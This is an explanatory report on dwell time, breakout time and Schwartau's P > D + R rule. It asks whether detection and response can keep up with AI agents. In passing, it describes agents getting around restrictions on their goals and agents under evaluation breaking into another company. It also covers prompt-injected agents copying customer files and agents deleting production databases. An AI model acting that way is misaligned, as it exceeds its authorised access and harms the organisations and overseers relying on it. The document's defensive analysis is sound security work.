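# Dwell time and detective controls for AI agents that act faster than responders

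## How defenders measure the race between harm and response

Dwell time is the time between an intruder gaining unauthorised access to a computer system and defenders detecting it. Security teams judge themselves by dwell time and by how long they then take to stop the intruder. Whether these times are short enough depends on how much the intruder can do in the meantime. In some intrusions, that now depends on the speed of an AI agent, which is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands or calling other software. An agent can start its next action as soon as the last one finishes, at any hour, while the people who answer alerts may need minutes to understand one.

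### The course of a breach and its clocks

A breach begins with first access, when an intruder logs in with a stolen password, for example, or exploits a flaw in an internet-facing server. From that first machine, the intruder looks around, collects more credentials and moves to other systems in the organisation. This move to other systems is called lateral movement. The intruder then does the main damage, such as copying out customer records or encrypting files for ransom. At some point, often too late, an alert fires or a person notices something odd. The security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches alerts and starts the response, checks whether the alert is real and cuts the intruder off.

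The standard American guide to incident response is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It divides the response into Detect, Respond and Recover. Respond includes containment, which keeps the incident from spreading, and eradication, which removes the intruder's ways back in. Recover means restoring systems from clean backups and confirming that they work. When the previous edition appeared in 2012, response and recovery usually took a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

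Four clocks run along this line.

| Clock | Starts at | Stops at |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | Start of the compromise | Detection |
| Time to contain | Detection | The point where the intruder or agent can do no further harm |
| Breakout time | First access | First move onto another system |
| Time to harm | First access, or an agent's first wrong action | The loss the defender most wants to avoid |

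Dwell time and time to contain add up to the period in which an intruder is free to act. Breakout time and time to harm measure how fast the intruder progresses. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days, and CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives an average breakout time of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions. Breakout time often serves as a stand-in for time to harm, but the two can differ, because an intruder who lands directly on the machine that holds the customer records can do harm without moving to another one.

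Time to harm is the most important measure, but there is little data on it. In *When to Invest in Security?*, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) examined 1,795 malware and hacking incidents in the VERIS Community Database, a collection of publicly disclosed breaches. They found an exact discovery time for 150 incidents and an exact time to data theft for five. In the four cases where they could compare the two times, the attackers took the data before anyone discovered the breach.

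Sources also differ in when they start and stop the clock. VERIS measures "time to containment" from the first compromise, so figures from that database include dwell time. *AIR* (2026), which describes an incident-response system that checks an AI agent step by step as it runs, measures detection within a single run. It warns that its timings are not directly comparable with dwell time, which analysts report per breach and which often spans days to months. "Detection" can also mean either the first alert or the moment a person learns of the intrusion. In an intrusion by an AI agent in July 2026, according to the training company SANS, alerts fired over a weekend at the wrong severity and nobody on call was paged. Dwell time in that case would look respectable if measured to the first alert, but not if measured to the moment a person knew.

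### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

A control is any measure that reduces a risk. NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) sorts controls by what they do. Preventive controls "reduce or eliminate specific instances of a vulnerability". NIST's example is a network divided into separate parts so that a problem in one part doesn't spread to the others. Detective controls "provide warning of a successful or attempted threat event", such as a program that tells the SOC when someone has downloaded unapproved software. Corrective controls offset the consequences after the event, such as antivirus software that quarantines a malicious file. NIST also lists deterrent controls, such as a warning banner on a login page, and compensating controls, which make up for a weakness in another control.

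A detective control stops harm only through the response it triggers, so whether it can replace a preventive control depends on how fast that response is.

Security people use "containment" for two things. Preventive containment is a set of limits, fixed in advance, on what an agent can reach or change. For example, the agent might run on a machine with no route to the production database, or its account might lack permission to delete backups. Containment during an incident stops something already under way. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives typical examples, including killing a rogue process, isolating a system from the network and revoking tokens, the digital keys that let software into other services. This second kind has to wait for detection and then a decision, while preventive containment works whether or not anyone is watching.

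### Schwartau's rule

The security writer Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, turned this race into a method for practitioners. Its central rule is:

P > D + R

P is the time for which a protection holds, D the time to detect an attack and R the time to react to it. The defence succeeds if P is longer than D and R combined. Makers of bank vaults reason this way, since they can measure how long a torch of a given temperature takes to burn through the wall. Of the clocks above, D is dwell time and R is time to contain. P corresponds to time to harm if that is defined, as Farhang and Grossklags define it, as the time an attacker needs to carry out the attack successfully.

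Schwartau argued in an article for *Cyber Defense Magazine* that nobody knows P for computer networks, because software has undiscovered flaws and administrators misconfigure good products or forget to switch them back on. Schwartau therefore sets P to zero and calls D + R the exposure time, E. With P at zero, the rule can never hold, so it no longer works as a pass-or-fail test and instead becomes a way to estimate how much damage an intruder can do during E. In Schwartau's example, a network's detection system needs 10 seconds, notifying someone takes 2 minutes, that person needs 5 more minutes to reach a place where they can act, and the fix takes another 2. The exposure time is 9 minutes and 10 seconds, of which 9 minutes are reaction.

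Setting P to zero is prudent when the barrier is a firewall of unknown quality, but it is too cautious when the agent lacks something it needs, such as credentials for a database and a network route to it. The agent may still find a way in, but finding one takes time, and a defender can at least test how long.

Reaction has two parts that behave differently, deciding and acting. Deciding includes triage, which means checking whether an alert is real and how urgent it is, and escalation, which means passing it to someone with the authority to act. (Nelson and colleagues use "elevation" for bringing in higher management and keep "escalation" mostly for adding resources.) Acting includes the technical step and the time it needs to take effect. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for autonomous cyber defence, points out that organisations have automated detection and scripted many response actions, but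 still leave people to make the decision that comes between the two. It argues that this division was sound while attacks moved at human speed.

Shutting down a critical service can do more harm than the intrusion, which is a good reason to leave the decision to people. Nelson and colleagues note that an organisation's leadership may keep that decision for itself. Schwartau proposed that management agree beforehand that under condition A the administrator should take reaction B and telephone the managers and lawyers afterwards. Deciding quickly is still not enough if nobody can act. Farhang and Grossklags give the example of an Ethiopian Airlines flight hijacked in February 2014 by its co-pilot, who told ground control about it. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 in the morning without an escort from the Swiss Air Force, which did not operate before 8 on weekdays.

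### The rule with probabilities

Schwartau's inequality treats each time as a single number, but each one varies. The 150 discovery times that Farhang and Grossklags collected ranged from 10 hours to 6 years. The average was 198 days, but defenders discovered about 23% of the attacks within 20 days and about 72% within 198 days. A team that compares its average response time with an attacker's average time therefore learns little about how often it will lose.

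Nuclear security engineers dealt with this problem in the 1970s. Sandia Laboratories developed a method called EASI, which calculates the probability of interruption. Sandia National Labs' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, a later version for personal computers, defines this as the probability that the response force arrives before the adversary completes its task. *Users Guide for EASI Graphics* (Sasser, 1978) works through a saboteur's path into a hypothetical plant: over a fence, across open ground, through a locked outer door, along a hallway and through a locked inner door. A camera on the open ground has a 30% chance of detecting the intruder, and the outer door's alarm has a 97% chance. An alarm has a 90% chance of reaching the guards, who take 4 minutes on average to respond.

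The saboteur needs an average of 3.6 minutes to get from the outer door to the target and finish. The guards need an average of 4 minutes to respond, 24 seconds longer than the saboteur, but the probability of interruption is still 0.352. Most of that comes from runs in which the camera detects the saboteur early, with more than 7 minutes left, and the rest from runs in which the guards are quicker or the saboteur slower than average. If the guards need 3 minutes instead of 4, the probability rises to about 0.88.

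A barrier in the hallway helps as much as faster guards. If it drops when the outer door's alarm goes off, and stretches the walk from half a minute to between 2 and 2.5 minutes, the probability that the guards arrive in time approaches 0.9. A stronger fence would add nothing, because in this model delay before the first sensor gives the guards no extra time. A monitor that scans continuously is different, since any delay gives it longer to detect the intruder. Preventive controls can therefore complement detective ones, because a limit that only slows an intruder can turn a response that would come too late into one that usually comes in time.

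The same idea carries over to software. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) defines prevention as the event that detection time plus mitigation time is shorter than time to harm, and asks how probable that event is. The simplest case assumes that harm and detection each arrive at random at a constant rate, h and d per second, independently of each other, and that mitigation always takes m seconds. Then:

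Probability of prevention = d / (d + h) × e^(−hm)

The first factor is the chance that detection comes before harm. The second is the chance that harm still has not happened when the responders finish, and better detection cannot raise it. The paper illustrates the formula with an assumed h of 0.02 per second, which gives an average time to harm of 50 seconds. If mitigation takes one minute, the second factor is 0.30, so even with instant, perfect detection, harm occurs before the responders finish about 70% of the time.

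The weak point is the assumption that time to harm and time to detection are independent, as *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* itself warns. An intruder who hurries may make more noise and trip alarms sooner, which helps the defender. It is worse for the defender when the harm itself raises the alarm, as sometimes happens when staff first learn of ransomware from files they cannot open. Detection then never comes before the harm, however short the average detection time in a yearly report.

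### An agent that takes two actions a second

Suppose an agent takes two actions a second, and detection takes 1 minute, triage 15 minutes and containment 14 minutes. The agent completes 3,600 actions in those 30 minutes. It takes only 120 of them before the alert, then 1,800 while an analyst works out whether the alert is real and 1,680 while someone shuts the agent down. Halving the detection time would therefore prevent 60 actions, while automating triage would prevent up to 1,800.

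Whether 3,600 actions are alarming depends on the time to harm. Suppose the worst outcome is the theft of a large archive through a slow connection, and the copying takes ten hours. The responders finish with nine and a half hours to spare. They will still have to clean up, since 3,600 actions can change a lot of files, but the detective control has acted as a preventive one by letting them stop the loss they cared about most. If ten hours is only an average, harm would arrive within the first 30 minutes in about 5% of cases under the constant-rate assumption above.

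Now suppose that the agent already holds a credential that can delete the production database and needs ten seconds to use it. It finishes the deletion after 20 actions, 50 seconds before the alert, so neither faster triage nor a better-staffed SOC can help. To prevent the deletion, the defender would have to detect, decide and act within ten seconds, 180 times as fast as in the example, which leaves no time for a human decision. The alternative is to take the credential away beforehand.

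The rate of two actions a second is an assumption. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) notes that no common measure of offensive and defensive tempo exists yet, and that reports of thousands of automated actions do not establish a measured advantage for either side. Counting actions also treats them all as equal, though one deletion can matter more than a thousand directory listings. Time to harm avoids both problems if the defender specifies which harm to measure.

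### Whose agent it is

The clocks start differently depending on whose agent is acting and whether anyone authorised what it does.

An outside attacker may use agents to break in. This case most resembles a traditional breach, because it has a moment of first access and lateral movement may follow. The attacker has reason to hide. The defender can contain the intrusion by shutting the attacker out, but does not control the agent and may see only the traces it leaves.

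An organisation's own agent may pursue something it should not, for example by getting around a restriction that blocks its goal. It starts inside the organisation's systems with working credentials, so there is no break-in to detect, and dwell time has to be measured from its first wrong action. However, the organisation can shut the agent down and record its actions and often its written reasoning. An agent can also belong to one organisation while being an outside intruder to another. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

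An authorised agent may also make a mistake, such as deleting live records when its instructions concerned a test copy. A monitor designed to detect intruders may not flag this, because the account is legitimate and the agent had permission for every command. The first wrong action may also be the harmful one, leaving no time to respond before the damage is done. Such a mistake may not even count as an incident, because the statutory definition in NIST's guide requires harm "without lawful authority" or a violation of law or policy. It would still count as an adverse event, which covers negative consequences whatever their cause. But an organisation whose response plan starts only when someone declares an incident could lose time arguing over whether it has one.

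## Mandiant's median dwell time, from months to two weeks

Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that organisations hire to investigate intrusions, has published a median dwell time for every year since 2011. The figure fell from 416 days in 2011 to 14 days in 2025. This drop may not mean that defenders notice intruders 30 times faster, because the median also depends on which intrusions Mandiant investigates and how soon the attackers reveal themselves. If defenders have improved that much, detection might yet keep up with AI agents.

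### How Mandiant gets its figure

The 2025 figure in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the targeted attacks that the firm's consultants investigated between 1 January and 31 December 2025. Each intrusion counts towards the year in which it was investigated, regardless of when it began. An intruder who broke in during 2025 and stays hidden until 2027 will therefore be counted in the 2027 figure, if at all.

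For each intrusion, Mandiant counts the days from the first evidence of malicious activity to detection. The count ends when the victim finds the intruder, through an alert or an observant employee, or when someone else tells the victim. This may be an outside body, such as the police or a security company, or the attacker, usually through a ransom note. An intrusion can therefore count as detected even if the victim's own defences did not detect it.

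Measured dwell time depends on what evidence survives. Some attackers install BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that gives them lasting access, on network equipment that cannot run ordinary security software. Mandiant puts the average dwell time in BRICKSTORM cases at 393 days, but the standard practice is to keep logs for 90 days. When the earliest evidence is gone, investigators cannot tell how the attackers got in, and the measured dwell time may be too short.

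A median suits dwell times because a few very long intrusions would greatly raise an average. If 19 intrusions last 10 days each and one lasts five years, the average is about 101 days and the median is 10. About 6% of the intrusions in the 2025 data had lasted more than a year.

| Year | Median, all cases (days) | Median where the victim found the intruder (days) | Share of cases that victims found themselves |
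|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | – | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | – | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | – | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 52% |

The periods are not all the same length. The 2021 figure covers 15 months, from October 2020 to December 2021 (Hurley, 2022, *Dwell time dips down, but hasty hackers still have the upper hand*).

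The share of intrusions that victims found themselves fell from 62% in 2017 to 37% in 2022, yet the overall median dwell time fell from 101 days to 16. The median fell from 57.5 days to 13 when victims found the intruder, and from 186 days to 19 when an outside party told them. A change in who found the intrusions therefore cannot explain the overall fall, but a change in the kind of attack could.

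### The cases behind the 14 days

In 2025, the median dwell time was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false or stolen identities to earn money for the regime. For ransomware it was 9 days. The median for all intrusions was 14 days, but only about a fifth of them lasted between a week and a month. Another 41.5% were discovered within a week, regardless of who reported them, and 38% lasted more than a month.

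Victims found 52% of the 2025 intrusions themselves, after a median of 9 days. Outside organizations reported 34%, after about 25 days, and attackers announced the remaining 14%, after 7 days.

The overall median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, and Mandiant has offered two explanations. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026*, the firm's summary of the report, that the rise probably reflects attackers' growing skill at evading defences. The full report cites the number of cases in which the intruders wanted long-term access, such as espionage and the IT workers. The second explanation fits the other figures better. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attacker groups Mandiant encountered, up from 8% the year before. Victims also found a larger share of the intrusions themselves, and did so a day sooner. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the median fell by 7 days, to 20.

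The report's comparison of median dwell time after outside notification, 25 days in 2025 against 11 in 2024, exaggerates the change. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gave separate 2024 medians of 26 days when an outside body told the victim and 5 days when the attacker did. The 11 days seems to combine both groups, so outside bodies were probably about as slow in 2024 as in 2025.

The ransomware cases show most clearly why a short dwell time is not necessarily a success. In 44% of them, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, through an extortion demand or the ransomware itself, after a median of 5 days. In 41%, the victim found the intruder by its own means, after a median of 12 days. The shorter dwell time in the first group means that the attackers finished quickly.

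### What a falling median can mean

Dwell time statistics have survivorship bias because they include only intrusions that someone detected. *Dwell time declining* (2024), a blog post from the security company Barracuda, notes that some attackers take what they came for and withdraw, keeping the ability to return. If nobody notices the theft later, the statistics omit some of the most successful intrusions.

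Mandiant's clients are not a random sample of victims either. An organisation that stops an intruder within minutes has little reason to hire outside investigators, and one that cannot afford them will not appear in the data however long the intruder stays. Leaving out the quickly stopped intrusions makes the median too long as a description of all intrusions. The absence of undetected intrusions makes it too short, and nobody knows which error is larger.

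The median can also change solely because the mix of cases changes. Suppose a firm investigates 100 intrusions a year. Some are ransomware attacks, in which the attackers announce themselves at times spread evenly over the first 10 days. The rest are quiet intrusions, which defenders discover at times spread evenly over 200 days. The median dwell time is 5 days for ransomware and 100 days for quiet intrusions, and neither changes from year to year.

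| Ransomware cases | Quiet cases | Overall median |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 75 days |
| 40 | 60 | 33 days |
| 60 | 40 | 8 days |

In the middle row, all 40 ransomware cases and 3 of the quiet ones have come to light by day 10. The median is the day the count reaches 50. The 7 more quiet cases needed turn up at 0.3 a day, which takes another 23 days. From the top row to the bottom, the median falls by almost 90%, although defenders don't detect anything sooner.

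Median dwell time can improve because attackers get faster and worsen because defenders detect more. Suppose the ransomware crews in the bottom row work twice as fast and announce themselves within 5 days. The median halves to about 4 days, and the victims have half as long to stop them. Suppose instead that the crews stay as they were, but defenders get better and uncover 30 intrusions, each more than 200 days old, that they would otherwise have missed. The median rises from 8 days to 25.

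It is harder to say how much of this actually happened. When the median fell to 10 days in 2023, Google Cloud acknowledged that ransomware was one of the causes but still called the fall a big win for defenders. In 2025, ransomware made up only 13% of Mandiant's investigations, too few to change the overall figures much. Excluding those cases would lower the share of intrusions discovered within a week from 41.5% to 40.5%.

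The share of long intrusions is a better test. In 2018, 32% of the intrusions in Mandiant's data had lasted more than six months. In 2025 the share was 13%, even after leaving out ransomware. Since ransomware rarely stays hidden that long, leaving it out of the 2018 data as well would widen the gap. Ransomware therefore cannot explain the whole fall, and some of the fall is probably due to better detection. Other quick attacks, such as stealing data and threatening to publish it, may also have become more common. Mandiant's data also leave out intrusions that nobody found.

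### IBM's longer clock

IBM's yearly study of the cost of data breaches found much longer detection times than Mandiant did. In the 2026 edition, organisations took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), from the law firm Baker Donelson, reports that the study covers 602 breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, which is almost the same period that Mandiant's 14-day median covers.

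Some of the gap arises because Mandiant reports a median while IBM reports a mean, which a few very long cases can raise tenfold. The two studies also cover different kinds of incidents. Mandiant investigates targeted attacks, but only 51% of the breaches in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) were malicious or criminal. Human error caused 26% and IT failures 23%. An accidental breach may involve no intruder, and the time to identify it is how long a mistake went unnoticed. IBM also excludes very small and very large breaches. Those in the 2025 study ranged from 2,960 to 113,620 records.

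Definitions and arithmetic may not fully explain the gap between IBM's and Mandiant's figures. For breaches disclosed by the attacker, IBM's average time to identify the breach was 183 days in its 2025 edition, while Mandiant's median was 7 days. IBM's research partner, the Ponemon Institute, gets its data by interviewing people at the affected organisations, who may date the start of a breach differently from an investigator working through logs. IBM warns that its sample is not scientific and that margins of error do not apply to it. *Policy without control* (2026), from the news site Emerging Europe, adds that IBM sells the kinds of security products that the findings favour. Mandiant also has an interest, since it sells help with intrusions.

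The trends differ even more than the levels. Between 2017 and 2025, Mandiant's median fell 86%, from 101 days to 14, while IBM's average time to identify a breach fell 5%, from 191 days to 181. If detection had improved as much everywhere as Mandiant's median suggests, IBM's figure should have fallen much further. More likely, much of the improvement was limited to particular kinds of intrusion, or the slowest cases stayed about as slow as before.

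IBM's figure of 64 days to contain a breach may overstate how long an intruder remained free to act. Time to contain, as defined earlier, ends when the intruder can do no further harm, and the 2019 edition of IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* likewise ends the life of a breach at its final containment. But IBM announced the 2025 figures as including the time to restore services, which can take weeks after the intruder has lost access.

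### When the clock starts for an authorised agent

If dwell time for an organisation's own AI agent were counted from first access, it would mostly measure how long the agent had been in service. The closest cases in the existing data are insiders who misuse access their employer gave them.

For a North Korean IT worker, dwell time reasonably starts at the first login, because the worker got the job by fraud and was never entitled to the access. Mandiant also investigated cases in which criminals bribed contractors for their credentials. A contractor might have worked honestly for years before taking the bribe, and nobody would count those years as dwell time. Most misbehaving agents resemble the contractor, since the organisation authorised their access and something went wrong later.

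The right starting point depends on what went wrong:

- If someone tampered with the agent before it went into service, the compromise began no later than deployment. Among organisations that reported security incidents involving their AI, IBM found in 2025 that 30% had suffered a supply chain compromise, for example through an altered plug-in.
- If an attacker took over the agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent reads, the compromise began when the agent read them. IBM found this in 17% of those organisations.
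- If nobody interfered and the agent went wrong by itself, the clock starts at its first wrong action.

Suppose an organisation deploys an agent on 1 March. On 20 May, the agent reads a web page with hidden instructions at 14:00 and copies the first customer file at 14:03, and an alert fires at 14:10. The dwell time is 80 days counted from deployment, 10 minutes from the injection and 7 minutes from the first wrong action. The same incident therefore looks much worse or much better than Mandiant's 14-day median, depending on where the count starts. For prompt injection, dwell time should be counted from the injection.

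The first wrong action can be hard to identify. A customer service agent may need to read customer records, so its first lookup is legitimate. If it has read 50,000 records by the evening, it has clearly gone wrong, but no single lookup marks the point where that happened. The organisation has to set a limit beforehand, such as 200 records an hour, and measure dwell time from when the agent exceeds it. Investigators may also find earlier wrong actions in the logs, which moves the start back and lengthens the dwell time. An organisation with thorough records can therefore look slower to detect problems than one that kept almost none.

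Many organisations are badly placed to do this. In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), Kessem notes that agents' accounts often hold elevated privileges and can be hard to inventory and monitor. Fewer than half of the organisations in IBM's 2026 study were actively securing such non-human accounts.

Legitimate access seems to slow detection, though the effect appears modest in IBM's figures. In the 2025 edition, organisations took an average of 194 days to identify a breach by a malicious insider, compared with 181 for all breaches. They identified insiders' honest mistakes after 162 days, which is sooner than average but still far too late when software can repeat a mistake thousands of times an hour.

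### When the harm comes early

Mandiant measures dwell time in whole days, which is precise enough for a spy who stays four months but too coarse to separate an agent that does its damage in ten seconds from one that takes ten hours. Two weeks is a long time even for human attackers. Google Cloud reported in 2024 that Mandiant's red teams, which break into clients' systems with permission to test them, needed five to seven days on average to reach their objectives. In 2025, 58.5% of intrusions went undetected for more than a week. Criminals can also divide the work, and in 2025 the median time for one group to hand its access to another was 22 seconds.

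Measuring dwell time in minutes would fix the units, but the median still wouldn't show how many incidents a team contained in time. Suppose a team detects five agent incidents after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 minutes, so its median dwell time is 3 minutes. If containment always takes another minute and the agent needs two and a half minutes to do serious harm in each incident, the team prevents that harm only in the incident it detected after 1 minute.

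If the team had cut the third detection from 3 minutes to 2, its median would have improved to 2 minutes, but it would still have lost the same four cases. If it had instead cut the second detection from 2 minutes to 1, it would have prevented one more loss, but the median would have stayed at 3. A team that wants to know whether its detection can substitute for a preventive control should report the share of cases in which it contained the agent before the harm, alongside the median.

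## CrowdStrike's breakout time and the 1-10-60 rule

Defenders need a deadline to judge whether they can stop intruders before they do harm, and dwell time does not give them one. In 2018, the security company CrowdStrike proposed using the moment when an intruder first moves from one machine to another. In 2025, criminals who made that move took 29 minutes on average, less than half the time CrowdStrike's target allows for a response.

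### Why CrowdStrike timed the first move

According to CrowdStrike's *Vendor Hype Gives New Meaning to the Term “Zero Trust Security”* (2021), dwell time showed how well organisations noticed intruders but gave them little practical help, because it did not separate the steps of an attack. CrowdStrike therefore chose to time one step, breakout, when an intruder moves on from the first machine they compromise. It argued that the first machine is almost never the one the intruder needs. A receptionist's laptop, for example, may hold nothing worth stealing. Defenders have only one machine to clean until breakout, after which the intruder may have several ways back in.

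CrowdStrike's first average breakout time, for 2017, was 1 hour and 58 minutes. Under the company's 1-10-60 rule, defenders should detect an intrusion within 1 minute, investigate it within 10 and remove the intruder within 60. CrowdStrike's *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) describes these as time limits for three consecutive steps, or 71 minutes in total. CrowdStrike's *The Myth of Part-Time Threat Hunting, Part 1* can be read as counting all three from the start, for a total of 60 minutes. Either way, a team that met the rule in 2017 would have finished at least 47 minutes before the average breakout.

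The rule was too slow for some intruders from the beginning. CrowdStrike found that Russian state groups broke out after an average of 18 minutes and 49 seconds in 2018. The company acknowledged that organisations facing such groups might have to act faster than the rule requires.

### From two hours to 29 minutes

| Year | Intruders counted | Average breakout time | Time left after a 71-minute response |
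|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | All | 1 h 58 min | 47 min |
| 2018 | All | 4 h 37 min | 3 h 26 min |
| 2019 | All | about 9 h | almost 8 h |
| 2020 | All | 4 h 37 min | 3 h 26 min |
| 2021 | Criminals | 98 min | 27 min |
| 2022 | Criminals | 84 min | 13 min |
| 2023 | Criminals | 62 min | 9 min too late |
| 2024 | Criminals | 48 min | 23 min too late |
| 2025 | Criminals | 29 min | 42 min too late |

The table joins two series because CrowdStrike's earlier averages include both state hackers and criminal groups, while its current ones cover only criminal groups. CrowdStrike attributes most of the rise in the average between 2017 and 2019 to a rapid increase in the number of criminal groups, which were less skilled than the state hackers. The average could therefore rise without any group slowing down.

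The news site TechTarget (2021) reported a fall in average breakout time from 4 hours 37 minutes in 2020 to 1 hour 32 minutes in the year to June 2021, but the first figure covers all intruders and the second appears to cover only criminals. CrowdStrike put the average for all intruders in the first part of 2021 at 2 hours 30 minutes. The company describes the latest change, from 48 minutes to 29, as a 65% increase in speed, which means that breakout took 40% less time.

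The rule's three times add up to 71 minutes, which has been longer than the average criminal breakout time since 2023. If the 60 minutes covers the whole response, the target has been longer than the average since 2024. In 2025, the average was 29 minutes. A team that met the first two targets exactly would have finished investigating after 11 minutes, leaving 18 minutes before the average breakout for a remaining step that the rule allows 60 minutes to complete. The fastest breakout of 2025 took 27 seconds, less than the one minute the rule allows for detection.

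Those 18 minutes have to cover much more than the SOC's work. Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, makes this point in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026). In many organisations, the SOC triages the alert and declares an incident but does not directly control the steps that remove an intruder. Other departments then deliberate over the response, and Hutchins writes that the whole process can take days. If removal alone takes 30 minutes, the average criminal will break out first even if an AI system triages the alert within milliseconds.

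Responders also have the full 29 minutes only if an alert fires at the moment of first access. Each minute of dwell time leaves them one minute less to investigate and respond.

### The 22-second hand-off

Some criminal groups specialise in getting into networks and pass their access to others, who steal data or deploy ransomware. Mandiant found this division of labour in 9% of its investigations in 2025, up from 4% in 2022. In those cases, the median time between the first group's earliest activity and the second group's fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

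The hand-off time is much shorter than the 29-minute breakout time, but the two figures measure different things. Hand-off time ends at the earliest trace of the second group, which is often just its malware. In many cases, the first group's software installs that malware automatically, so nobody from the second group has to be at a keyboard. The first group used to advertise its access on an underground forum and wait for a buyer, but now the second group may order the access in advance. Once more than half of the hand-offs are automatic, the median falls to seconds, however long the other sales take.

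A 2025 case shows how much time defenders can have to respond. An employee visited a compromised website, and the browser downloaded a small program that downloads other malware. The program did nothing for about 70 minutes, then installed a ransomware group's tool, which the group's operators began using about 45 minutes later. The defenders thus had almost two hours to clean a single machine. They did not, and the operators moved through the network, stole terabytes of data, destroyed the backups and deployed ransomware.

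The 22-second figure means defenders can no longer count on the hours it used to take attackers to find a buyer for stolen access. It doesn't measure breakout time or time to harm. An alert about ordinary malware may be the only warning before a serious attack, so Mandiant recommends giving such alerts high priority and removing the malware before an attacker starts using it.

### Did AI cause the speed-up?

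In the press release for its 2026 report, CrowdStrike (2026) writes that average breakout time fell to 29 minutes "as AI accelerated attacks". There is some support for this in the report. Punk Spider, the most active ransomware group of 2025, used scripts written by Google's Gemini to extract credentials from backup software. Intruders need credentials to move to other machines, so such scripts could plausibly shorten the time to breakout. Attacks by groups that use AI also rose by 89% in a year.

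The 89% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't show what the groups used AI for. One used it to translate the text of its lures, and another to invent job applicants, neither of which helps an intruder move through a network. The full report is also more cautious than the press release. In it, CrowdStrike says that AI mainly improved techniques attackers already had, and that attackers had evidently not widely adopted agents that work with little supervision.

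Hutchins objects that breakout times were already falling before generative AI was widely available. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, too late to explain much of the 2022 fall from 98 minutes to 84. CrowdStrike's older figures strengthen the objection, because criminals' average breakout time was more than nine hours in 2018 and had fallen by over 80% by 2021. At the time, CrowdStrike linked the faster attacks to criminals who rent out ransomware and to brokers who sell access to networks. In one attack in the second half of 2020, a criminal group moved from a compromised server to a second machine in 4 minutes and 7 seconds.

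But the decline could have begun for one reason and continued for another. Since 2021, the average has fallen by 14, 22, 14 and 19 minutes in successive years, which looks steady. As a share of the previous year's average, those falls were 14%, 26%, 23% and 40%, so the decline has sped up since ChatGPT appeared, as one would expect if AI had begun to help attackers. However, the criminals' average also fell by more than 40% a year between 2018 and 2021, so a 40% fall can happen without AI.

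Hutchins looked for a reliable comparison of breakout times with and without AI, which would be better evidence, but found none. Mandiant, which investigates a different set of intrusions, does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. AI may have contributed to the latest fall in breakout time, but CrowdStrike has not shown that AI caused it.

Hutchins adds that the usual routes through a network are simple enough to automate with a Python script, and that most attackers haven't bothered because they already succeed often enough. This is a good reason to doubt that AI was necessary for the speed-up, but AI could still make a difference later. If the effort of writing the script holds attackers back, a model that writes it for them removes that obstacle.

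The 2025 averages also don't include what AI agents have done since. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which covers the year to June 2026, says that AI agents now trigger detection leads at 2.5 times the human rate. But a lead is only something for a threat hunter to check. CrowdStrike's systems produce more than 14 million leads a day, and its hunters send customers about 36,000 notifications and alerts a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads. The ratio of 2.5 is therefore weak evidence of how many attacks involve agents.

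The cause matters for predicting next year's breakout time, but it matters less for a team with an intruder in its network today, which has 29 minutes whatever the cause. Hutchins concludes that organisations should rely on prevention and on isolating machines automatically instead of trying to act faster than attackers.

### What the average leaves out

A team that beats the average breakout time may still be too slow to stop most intruders. Suppose nine intruders break out 10 minutes after first access and a tenth breaks out after 200 minutes. The average is 29 minutes. A team that contains each intruder 25 minutes after first access beats that average, but nine of the ten will already have broken out.

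CrowdStrike's data for 2020 show a similar pattern. Criminals took more than an hour on average to move to another machine, but in 44% of their intrusions they did so in less than 30 minutes. To set a response target, a team would need to know how many intruders break out within 5, 10 or 20 minutes, and then decide what share it is willing to let break out before it responds.

The average can also fall because defenders improve. CrowdStrike calculated its 2020 average only from intrusions in which a breakout occurred, so it excluded intruders whom defenders removed before they could break out. Suppose ten intruders would need 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 minutes to break out, an average of 55. If defenders start removing everyone who is still on the first machine after 65 minutes, the four slowest drop out of the data. The other six average 35 minutes, although none of them has become faster.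 Some of the decline since 2021 may have happened this way, but the averages alone cannot show how much.

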